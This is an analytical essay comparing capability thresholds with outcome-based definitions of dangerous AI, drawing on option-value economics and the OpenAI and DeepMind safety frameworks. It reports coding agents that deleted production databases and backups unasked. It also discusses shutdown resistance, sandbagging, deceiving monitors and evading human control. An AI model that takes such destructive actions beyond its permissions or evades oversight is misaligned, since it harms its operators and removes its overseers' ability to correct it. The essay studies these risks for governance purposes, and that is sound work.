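# Defining dangerous AI by irreversibility of effects instead of capability benchmarks

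## What are the two ways of calling an AI system dangerous?

AI companies and governments mostly decide which AI systems need special precautions by assessing them before deployment. A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards, and several leading companies base their safety policies on such thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The alternative is an outcome criterion, a test of danger based on what a system's use leads to. The relevant outcomes are irreversible effects, loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the system) and shutdown resistance (the system acts in ways that prevent or delay its being switched off).

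If a company lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks by operating software tools) run its servers, an examiner can judge the danger in two ways. One is by capability, which means giving the agent coding problems and simulated break-ins and checking whether its scores exceed a threshold. The other is by outcomes. Here the examiner asks what lasting damage the agent could do, including whether it could wipe the customer database, whether it could reach the backups, and whether the engineers would notice in time and be able to stop it. The test scores are only loosely related to these questions, because deleting a database takes one command, which a mediocre agent can issue as well as a brilliant one.

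Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage. The founder says in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds: AI agent deletes company database* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided by itself to delete a storage volume. The deletion required no confirmation, and the latest backups were in the same volume.

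The cloud provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Days later it did, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and it then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. The nine-second deletion had looked irreversible but turned out to be reversible, for reasons unrelated to the model.

### From computation to harm

Tests of danger differ mainly in which stage of a causal chain they apply to. Training uses computation and produces capabilities, the model has some tendency to use them, people may lose control of the model, and harm may follow.

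| Link in the chain | What to ask about the server agent | When anyone can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much computation went into the model? | Before training starts |
| Capability | Can it find and delete the backups? | Once there is a model to test |
| Propensity | How often does it take a destructive shortcut unasked? | In tests, if it behaves there as it does in use |
| Loss of control | Can the engineers still direct, change or stop it? | In use, or in a realistic rehearsal |
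| Realised harm | What is gone, and can anyone bring it back? | Afterwards, sometimes days afterwards |

The lower rows are closer to what people care about but can't be known as early. Training compute is the extreme case. Developers can forecast it before they begin, but it is only weakly tied to harm: *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures as ways to raise a model's abilities with no extra compute.

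Capability is a closer measure of danger, but an agent that can delete every volume on a server may never do so unasked. Propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, therefore has a separate row. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates assessing the capabilities that would let a system undermine human control from assessing how often and why systems use them.

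*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists three conditions for the severe loss-of-control scenarios it examines: capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system its opportunity. It describes the environment by the importance of the processes the system touches, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions. The server agent scores high on all three of these features, while the same model answering customers' questions in a chat window scores low. An evaluator could therefore know everything about the model and still not know whether a particular use of it is dangerous.

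Nor do the links always come in order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method from safety engineering that separates a hazardous state of a system from the loss that may follow, and sorts the routes into the hazardous state by where the control process fails. For the servers, the routes would look like this:

- An engineer has accurate information and gives a bad order.
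- An engineer gives a bad order because the logs are wrong or late.
- An engineer gives the right order, "halt", and it never reaches the machine.
- The order arrives and the process carries on regardless.

In the first two cases, harm can occur even if the agent obeys perfectly. The last two are failures of control, but a network fault or a bug could cause either without the agent resisting. The same paper lists loss of human control over internal infrastructure among an AI developer's unacceptable losses, along with lost revenue and reputation. For that developer, losing control is itself a harm, whatever follows.

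### Effects, relations and behaviour

Discussions of AI risk often group the outcome criteria together, but they describe different kinds of things. Irreversibility is a property of an effect, such as the loss of a database, regardless of its cause. Roughly, an effect is irreversible if nobody can restore an equivalent state within a stated time and at a feasible cost. Uncontrollability is a relation between a system and the people who oversee it, so the same agent can be under control in a firm that monitors it well and out of control in a careless one. Shutdown resistance is a behavior of the system.

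An obedient agent can do permanent damage. Suppose an engineer tells a server agent to clear an old disk, and the agent clears it, but the disk held the only copy of a set of customer records. The agent followed its instructions and would have stopped if anyone had asked. PocketOS is a poor example because, by the founder's account, nobody ordered the deletion. A Swedish case from October 2026 shows that the agent's attitude matters little to the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026), an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a television competition weeks before its release, and the backup system failed. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and whether months of lost work count as irreversible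 depends on how much time and money one allows for the repair.

Resistance can also be harmless. A chatbot might ignore the command to end its session and argue with whoever typed it. If it runs on its maker's server and has no tools, an operator can stop the process there, and the resistance will only have delayed the shutdown by a few minutes.

Published model weights are the reverse case. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Once a developer has published the weights and strangers have copied them, nobody can recall the copies, even though a file on a disk does nothing to prevent its own deletion. It is less clear whether anyone has lost control, because each downloader can shut down their own copy but the developer can't shut down any of them.

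A rule against systems that resist shutdown would therefore miss the cleared disk and the published weights, while a rule against irreversible effects would not cover the chatbot until it had tools. The remedies differ too. After an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live data in July 2025, the company's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development and production databases and better rollback, as Fortune reported in *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Those changes make a deletion less likely to reach live data and easier to undo, but they don't change the model's abilities.

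### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has the least settled meaning of these outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A stop button that fails for an hour does not meet this definition. The last clause makes a form of irreversibility part of what loss of control means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition because it is narrow, and bases a scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

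Other definitions drop the condition about recovery. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic system with no goal of its own can qualify. At the low end, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts a chatbot getting round a guardrail as technically a loss-of-control event.

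Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found the same split in official texts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that loss of control is irreversible, whereas the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report implied that there was no clear way to regain control. They propose grading events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though this requires sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. The PocketOS incident would be a deviation.

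In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic complaint that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and insist that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. This definition handles the published weights rather well, since the developer and the downloader can have different degrees of control over the same model. It also means that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a firm whose agent has scrambled its records can no longer run its business, even though the agent has not taken control of anything. But the definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time, which makes the concept useful for diagnosis but awkward to use in a law. For a rule,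 it is probably better to ask whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the system, and to treat recovery as a separate question.

### Defining danger and choosing a trigger

Some of the disagreement over capability tests and outcome criteria arises because people are answering different questions. A definition of danger states what makes a system dangerous. A trigger is the fact or finding that brings a duty or power into force. In drink-driving law, the danger is that a drunk driver kills someone, and the trigger is a reading on a breath test. The reading is not itself the harm, but it lets the police act before a crash. A definition has to be right about what matters, while a trigger has to be something an official can establish in time and defend in a dispute.

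Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply this kind of separation by distinguishing the metric of a threshold from its function. They would use training compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. The principled basis for both is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and size of harm. Other industries have these. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, though, they judged risk estimates too unreliable to carry decisions, and so they proposed working backwards:

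1. Decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable.
2. Map the pathways that lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that level the trigger, and attach the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

A regulator might start from a maximum yearly chance that a firm permanently loses its customers' data, and end with a test of whether an agent can break into a separate backup account. The capability threshold is then justified by the outcome it is meant to prevent, but it is only as good as the second step's map from outcomes to capabilities. The PocketOS deletion took no unusual skill, so that agent would have stayed below a threshold based on a study of skilled sabotage.

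Someone who defines danger by irreversible effects can accept capability tests as triggers. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, but they still treat the harm as the danger. The harder disagreement is about whether an outcome can itself be the trigger.

### An early search for red lines

Karl von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, started from a practical question: what should a global law against "dangerous AI" prohibit? The post rejects human-level intelligence as the line. A system with superhuman strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war, von Wendt argued, while being unable to recognise an image. In place of a comparison with humans, the post lists features of a system that someone might measure:

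- the breadth of its capabilities
- its complexity, for instance its number of parameters
- its opaqueness to people trying to understand it
- the scope and precision of its model of the world
- its strategic awareness, meaning how far it takes account of itself as part of its own plans
- its stability, since a system that keeps changing is harder to predict
- its computing power

Nearly all of these features come early in the causal chain. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, a companion essay, gives the fullest statement of the outcome they are meant to predict. It defines an AI as uncontrollable if it can "circumvent or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions" or to restrict its influence. The essay describes a contest in which people try to correct or switch off the system, and the system wins if it reaches its goal anyway. It calls launching such a system irreversible.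 The early proposal thus already paired an outcome definition with upstream triggers, but it lacked the step between them. Von Wendt acknowledged that it was unclear how the features interact or whether any of them has a threshold.

Von Wendt deliberately left connection to the outside world out of the definition of dangerous AI, arguing that dynamite is dangerous even with no match nearby. Likewise, a system that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, because somebody may connect it later. One commenter objected that dynamite has its explosive power from the start, whereas a learning system acquires its most dangerous abilities through contact with the world. The analogy suits a law on what people may build, which should assume that someone will eventually connect the system. It is less useful to a firm deciding whether to give an agent its server passwords, because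 the firm is deciding whether to make the connection.

Later proposals moved towards conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples of lines that AI systems must not cross. By February 2026 a LessWrong post, *Smokey, this is not Nam, or already over the red line* (2026), was citing von Wendt's list as one of several sets of lines that developers had already crossed. Von Wendt replied in the comments that the 2022 post had never set specific lines, and that a red line should be a rule for developers' decisions, such as a limit on compute or a required safety test, rather than a trigger for stopping development. The post's author answered that unenforced lines do harm, because each one that developers cross without consequence makes the next easier to ignore.

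## Why should harm that cannot be undone count for more?

A criterion based on irreversible effects treats a harm as worse if it is permanent. One reason is that a permanent harm lasts longer, so it is usually larger. A regulator could account for this by measuring the size of each possible harm, without asking whether anyone can reverse it. Economists in the 1970s found another reason, which is that people who do something they can't undo can't use what they learn afterwards to change it.

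Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authority doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the forest. If it keeps the trees and few visitors come, it can still log them later, but if it logs them and then learns that people would have valued the forest highly, it can't bring the forest back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should reduce its estimate of the expected benefits of logging to account for the options that logging destroys. It can therefore be right to wait even when logging looks better on average. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea in the same year.

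Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, might learn more, and faces at least one irreversible choice. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and expected values are enough to show how it works.

### A release decision, worked through

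Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish a trained model's weights, which it could never recall. It estimates a 90% chance that publication is safe and brings a benefit of 10 units, and a 10% chance that publication leads to a harm of 80 units. The developer could instead hold the weights back for a year of testing, which would reveal whether publication is safe. The delay would reduce the benefit of a safe release from 10 units to 8.

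| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to recall | +10 | −80 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, publish only if safe | +8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | +10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because in the bad case the developer finds out and drops the release. A developer that compared publishing now only with never publishing, which is worth 0, would still publish now.

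All of that 7.2 comes from learning. If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, releasing would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 80 = −0.8, so it would do better to abandon the release and get 0. The quasi-option value of holding back is therefore 7.2. But waiting also means giving up the 1 that publishing at once would be worth, so the developer is 6.2 better off overall. That 6.2 is the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two quantities are distinct, although writers on the subject easily confuse them.

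In the last row of the table, the developer can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which limits the loss to 5. Publishing now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, more than the 7.2 from waiting a year to test. The model has the same abilities and the same chance of causing trouble in every row, so it would get the same score on a capability test each time. But the right decision changes with whether the developer can withdraw it.

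The developer should publish now if the loss before a recall would be below 18, and wait if it would be above 18. At 18 the two options are equal, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 18 = 7.2, the value of waiting. The calculation does not depend on whether the harm is "really" reversible. A harm of 80 that someone repairs using resources worth 80 has the same effect on the result as a harm of 80 that nobody ever repairs.

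This is close to how economists use the word. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility. In the first, it is an aspect of how serious a harm is. In the second, which is standard in the economics of options, it means sunk costs, or money that nobody can get back. Spending on an advertising campaign is a sunk cost. Spending on a new office computer is partly one, because the computer resells for much less than it cost. Money deposited in a bank account is not a sunk cost, because it can be withdrawn.

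### The chance of learning

The example has assumed that a year of testing always settles the question. If it does so only with probability *q*, and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 7.2 × *q*. That exceeds the 1 from publishing now only if *q* is above 1/7.2, or about 14%. This threshold is low because the possible harm is so large compared with the loss from delay. Someone who argues for a pause should still explain what people will find out during it. If nobody runs any tests, or the tests can't detect the harm in question, the developer gives up the 1 from publishing now and gains nothing.

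The original result also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that the authority learns the same facts over time whatever it decides about the forest. This is less plausible for a new technology than for a forest, where the public's taste for wilderness will become clear whether or not anyone logs this one. If some of a model's harmful uses come to light only when thousands of outside users try it, a developer that doesn't release the model may learn very little. The developer could partly solve this by letting people use the model on its own servers, where it can cut off access. It would then learn from real use while still in something like the last row of the table.

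The argument also has some more technical limits. The redwood choice is all or nothing, and Hanemann's 1989 paper notes that some of its conclusions need modifying when a decision-maker can choose any level of development in between. A developer has such intermediate choices if it can release a smaller version of a model, or release it to a few hundred researchers. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The preference holds wherever information becomes more valuable the more flexibility one has. This seems to describe the release decision, because a test result is worth little to a developer that has already published the model.

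### Losses that do not average out

Quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open until more is known, is only part of the case for treating permanent harm differently. It is zero when waiting would bring no new information, yet most people would still see a difference between an extinction and a very large repair bill.

*What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* (Persson, 2016) gives an argument that does not depend on learning, based on the philosopher Per Sandin's comparison with insurance companies. An insurer tries to maximise its expected monetary value, but only among decisions that cannot lead to bankruptcy. The average is a sensible guide over many ordinary deals because good and bad results roughly cancel out, but a bankrupt insurer can make no more deals to offset the loss.

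Suppose the developer in the release decision publishes ten such models in turn, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster. The expected total is still positive, at 10, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. A developer that could absorb a loss of 80 and carry on might reasonably accept those odds. But if the first disaster would end everything, no later success could make up for it, and the positive expected total is a weak reason to take the risk.

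Persson reserves extra precaution for losses that are severe, irreversible and irreplaceable. A bankruptcy is final for the company, but its employees can find other jobs and its owner can start another firm, so society may have no reason for special precautions. Society would have a reason if the company were irreplaceable, for instance as the country's only source of a strategic commodity. No standard wording of the precautionary principle mentions irreplaceability, but Persson argues that the emphasis on irreversibility makes no sense without it. This seems right to me about the bankruptcy case, and it implies that an AI system permanently destroying one firm's database would rarely justify extra precaution from society's point of view, however final the loss was for the firm.

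In his paper on environmental harm, Sunstein describes a related idea from environmental ethics. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that they never valued it on the same scale as money. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. The release decision leaves this out, because writing "80" for the harm already puts it on the same scale as the gains. But incommensurability is of little use to a regulator because, as Sunstein says, it supports only a certain way of thinking about the loss and no particular level of precaution, whereas option value supports a definite willingness to pay more.

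### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal version of these ideas is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Under the full text, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, states are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

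*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes a structure that the philosopher Neil Manson found in every version of the principle. Each version specifies some damage, a state of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. In Principle 15, the damage is serious or irreversible, the knowledge falls short of full certainty, and the remedy is whatever is cost-effective. Because the damage only has to be serious or irreversible, not both, a literal reading covers even a trivial change if it is permanent.

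Principle 15 is also weaker than it sounds. Turner and Hartzell point out that it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse, so a government that does nothing and gives another reason still complies. The Wingspread statement, which a conference of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, goes further and calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment. But it omits irreversibility, and Turner and Hartzell complain that it doesn't specify who must pay or how much precaution is too much.

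Sunstein's proposal is more specific because it starts from option value. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes an irreversible harm precautionary principle, under which regulators who face an irreversible harm but lack information about its size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The premium need not be money. In the release decision, it would be the loss from spending a year on testing. If testing caused a loss of more than 6.2 in addition to the loss from delay, the developer in the example would do better to publish at once.

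Keeping an option open sometimes requires substantial action. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better evidence on climate change, so they have to cut emissions now. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn", and cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest early cuts preserve the chance to stop warming later at a lower cost. A developer with unpublished weights, by contrast, can keep its options open by leaving them unpublished.

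American law already uses irreversibility in more limited ways. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts have insisted that agencies do so before making the commitment. This duty to examine and disclose doesn't forbid the project. Courts also ask whether a plaintiff faces "irreparable harm" before granting a preliminary injunction, though Sunstein notes that the harm must also be serious.

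### Is everything irreversible?

Critics have asked whether the word "irreversible" distinguishes some changes from others. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and asks whether each merely describes a change or also evaluates it. Persson takes the weakest sense from Manson's work, in which everything that happens is irreversible because time runs one way. Sunstein gives everyday examples. Somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back, and even where divorce is easy, a couple who part will always have been married.

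Manson also gives a harder case, in which an official must decide whether to dam a river. The dam will kill all the native trout, but a later government could remove it and restock the river with trout from elsewhere. Persson replies that whether the effect is irreversible depends on what people value. It may well be reversible if they care about having trout to catch or eat, but not if they care about the native trout, and no scientist can decide for them which they care about.

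Environmental researchers haven't agreed on a definition of irreversibility. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. Some authors meant that a change would last beyond the timescales people care about, while others meant a final end, such as extinction.

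Manson's criticism seriously weakens any rule that uses "irreversible" as a yes-or-no label. It does much less to weaken the argument from option value, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to an acceptable state. After discussions with Manson, the legal scholar J.B. Ruhl treated irreversibility as a matter of degree in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* (2007), measured by how hard it is to return a system to roughly the path it was on. Ruhl calls the worst cases "high-resistance irreversibility", where returning may take more effort than a society can manage, if anyone can work out how to do it at all. In the release decision, the loss of 18 at which waiting becomes the better choice is a point on such a scale.

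Ruhl also doubts that people can predict which changes will prove irreversible. The PocketOS deletion is a small example, since the cloud provider reversed it after first indicating that it couldn't. The calculation can include this uncertainty. If the developer thinks recall might work, publishing now is worth between 1 and 8.5, and it is better than waiting only if the developer is at least about 83% sure that recall will succeed.

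### Permanent losses from delay

Delay can also harm people. Sunstein observes that if a government postpones an oil project in Alaska for five years, people go without the oil they would have had in those years. Precautions can also be irreversible in the economist's sense. A power company that builds cleaner plants to meet a new rule can't recover the money if the rule proves unnecessary, and a country that switches from coal to nuclear power takes on other lasting risks. Sunstein concludes that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". The economist Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, accepted that for climate policy one can't tell in the abstract whether uncertainty and irreversibility together favour acting sooner or later.

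Manson raised a more extreme form of the objection against what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. It is also possible that the precautions would lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare this with a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, that God might punish people who believe only to be on the safe side. Requiring some evidence of a threat avoids the problem, but they warn that if regulators require too much, the principle no longer applies under the scientific uncertainty it was meant for.

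The release decision already includes the loss from delay, since waiting reduces the gain from a safe model from 10 to 8 and the missing 2 is never recovered. The loss would be larger if patients went without a treatment during the testing year that the model would have helped researchers find. Waiting would still be the better choice unless this additional loss exceeded 6.2. But if a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model next week, waiting protects nobody, because the harm will occur whatever the developer does.

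The objection defeats any automatic presumption in favour of waiting, but it doesn't show that waiting and publishing are equally permanent. A developer that waits can normally publish a month later, having lost a month's benefits, while one that publishes can't reverse the decision. This asymmetry is weaker when delay permanently closes an opportunity or leads to deaths, and the decision then requires an estimate of the losses on each side.

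Regulators can also act too late. Persson cites benzene, asbestos and lead in petrol, which people kept breathing in while officials waited for conclusive proof of harm. The permanent losses in those cases came from delaying precautions, so the argument that delay causes harm doesn't by itself favour people who want to release something.

### Permanent changes for the better

Irreversibility is not bad in itself. Persson remarks that ridding the world of some great evil would be a better achievement if it were permanent. Ruhl calls the concept "normatively neutral" and complains that writers on climate and sustainability treat irreversible effects as always harmful. Many irreversible changes hardly matter, such as crushing a boulder for gravel (Sandin's example) or losing a wisdom tooth (Sunstein's).

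This objection succeeds against a rule that counts permanence alone, including a literal reading of "serious or irreversible" in Principle 15. A workable outcome criterion must also require the change to be harmful and severe. The objection does not defeat the argument from option value, which depends on uncertainty about whether a permanent change will be good. A laboratory can't take back a published recipe for a cheap antibiotic, but it has little to learn by waiting if it is confident that the drug is safe. The same applies to model weights. With the other figures unchanged, the developer should publish immediately if the chance of harm is below about 2.4%, even though the release is permanent and a year of testing would remove all uncertainty.

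## How do AI companies decide that a model is dangerous?

Calculating whether to publish a model's weights requires an estimate of the chance of harm, which developers have no reliable way to make. Most of the leading companies therefore ask whether a model has an ability that would make a catastrophe much more likely, because that is easier to test. They make if-then commitments, in which a company promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. That level is called the capability threshold, or tripwire.

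METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced policies of this kind in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to publish one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea, says one purpose was to create "forcing functions". If a company has said publicly that training a model with certain abilities is unsafe until certain protections exist, it has a strong reason to get those protections ready.

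### From a feared attack to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the mechanism in detail. OpenAI issued this second version in April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It covers abilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For biological weapons, the reasoning runs like this:

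1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. In this case, terrorists without specialist training make a known biological weapon with a model's help.
2. It works out which ability would make that much more likely. The model would have to give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered.
3. It picks tests that stand in for the ability. These cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work and ordering materials online.
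4. It sets the safeguards that a crossing requires. The company must tighten security around the model, and must protect it against misuse before outsiders can use it.

OpenAI calls this level High. At the next level, Critical, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or run the whole process of making a weapon without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High abilities. If a model has Critical abilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

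OpenAI sets in advance a score on its automated tests that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to get harmful help from the model. The panel also advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

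Testers try to find the most the model could do in an attacker's hands. They use a version that rarely refuses and connect it to the best available software tools. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also train the model further on the dangerous task, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get the model to do more.

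The third step is probably the weakest. A model that answers questions about laboratory work correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through it, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would show whether it can. The fourth step has a different problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but says the passages on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own panel judges what is sufficient.

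### Irreversibility as a filter

OpenAI doesn't set thresholds for every danger. It tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has, or could build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
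- Net new: nobody could have brought the harm about in that form, or at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

The last criterion is close to an outcome criterion, since it concerns the harm and whether anyone could repair it. But OpenAI applies it only when choosing which abilities to watch. After that, a model's capabilities determine whether it crosses the threshold for action. Someone testing a model's knowledge of pathogens doesn't ask whether an epidemic is reversible, because OpenAI already considered that when it chose the category.

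Because the criterion uses the word "or", a sudden harm qualifies even if people could repair all of it within a year. The criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still remedy, presumably because there would be time to respond. Permanence matters most for self-improvement. OpenAI listed this category separately in 2025 partly because it considered the risk "potentially irremediable". Its concern was that AI research might speed up until the company's oversight could no longer identify new dangers, including dangers to human control of the system.

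A risk has to meet all five criteria, so permanence alone is never enough. The loss of PocketOS's database would have failed on severity even if nobody had recovered the data. OpenAI puts shutdown resistance under "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and break the law in ways that together amount to severe harm. This is a Research Category, so OpenAI studies the ability but has set no High or Critical threshold for it. OpenAI explained that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". The only response it lists is to make this a tracked category.

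Two other Research Categories cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. One is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than in real use, and the other is undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or programs that monitor it. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked field, its safeguards must work despite any such tendency that testers find. No comparable requirement applies to a deceptive model that is below every tracked threshold.

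Under this arrangement, a risk can be severe and permanent and still have no threshold because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI can reasonably say that a threshold nobody can measure would leave its staff arguing about every model. But this also means there is no separate threshold for a system that can stop people from switching it off, which many would regard as the clearest case of dangerous AI.

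OpenAI also considers whether it can keep a model under control. A model that is good at hacking might break out of its test environment or disable the software that monitors it, which would make it hard for OpenAI to track every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) before it uses a model with High cybersecurity abilities on a large scale internally. One acceptable safeguard is to give the model too few permissions and channels to cause that harm. This means OpenAI can accept a model above the threshold by restricting its access, without reducing its abilities.

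### Loss of control, graded by ability

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adds loss of control to the risks the company assesses, and defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The category also includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The severity threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, which is far lower than in the Preparedness Framework.

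That is a definition by outcome. When OpenAI grades the risk, however, it goes back to abilities:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks of many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests |
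| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

The tiers describe only the model, but control also depends on the people and equipment around it. If a stop command never reaches the server running an agent in Tier 1, the lowest tier, the engineers have lost control of the agent by OpenAI's definition. They might still have control of a Tier 3 model if it runs on a sealed computer and an engineer is standing by the power switch.

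Grading this way is practical for OpenAI because it can test autonomy and deception before release but can't check how every customer would shut the model down. Ability also matters more as it grows, because a model that can fool any monitor may be controllable only on that sealed computer. The last cell of the table is the closest to a real test of control, and it already depends on something outside the model, since a developer could move the same model down a tier by building a better monitor.

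OpenAI describes all the tiers except those for self-improvement as exploratory and warns that they may change substantially. It is even more doubtful about harmful manipulation, such as election interference, where it thinks monitoring how a model is used after release may work better than any test of its abilities beforehand.

Google DeepMind has had the same difficulty, because it fears losing control of a model but its testers measure awareness and stealth. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In 2025 the framework included levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reached the first of these if it was aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. That September the company extended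 the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

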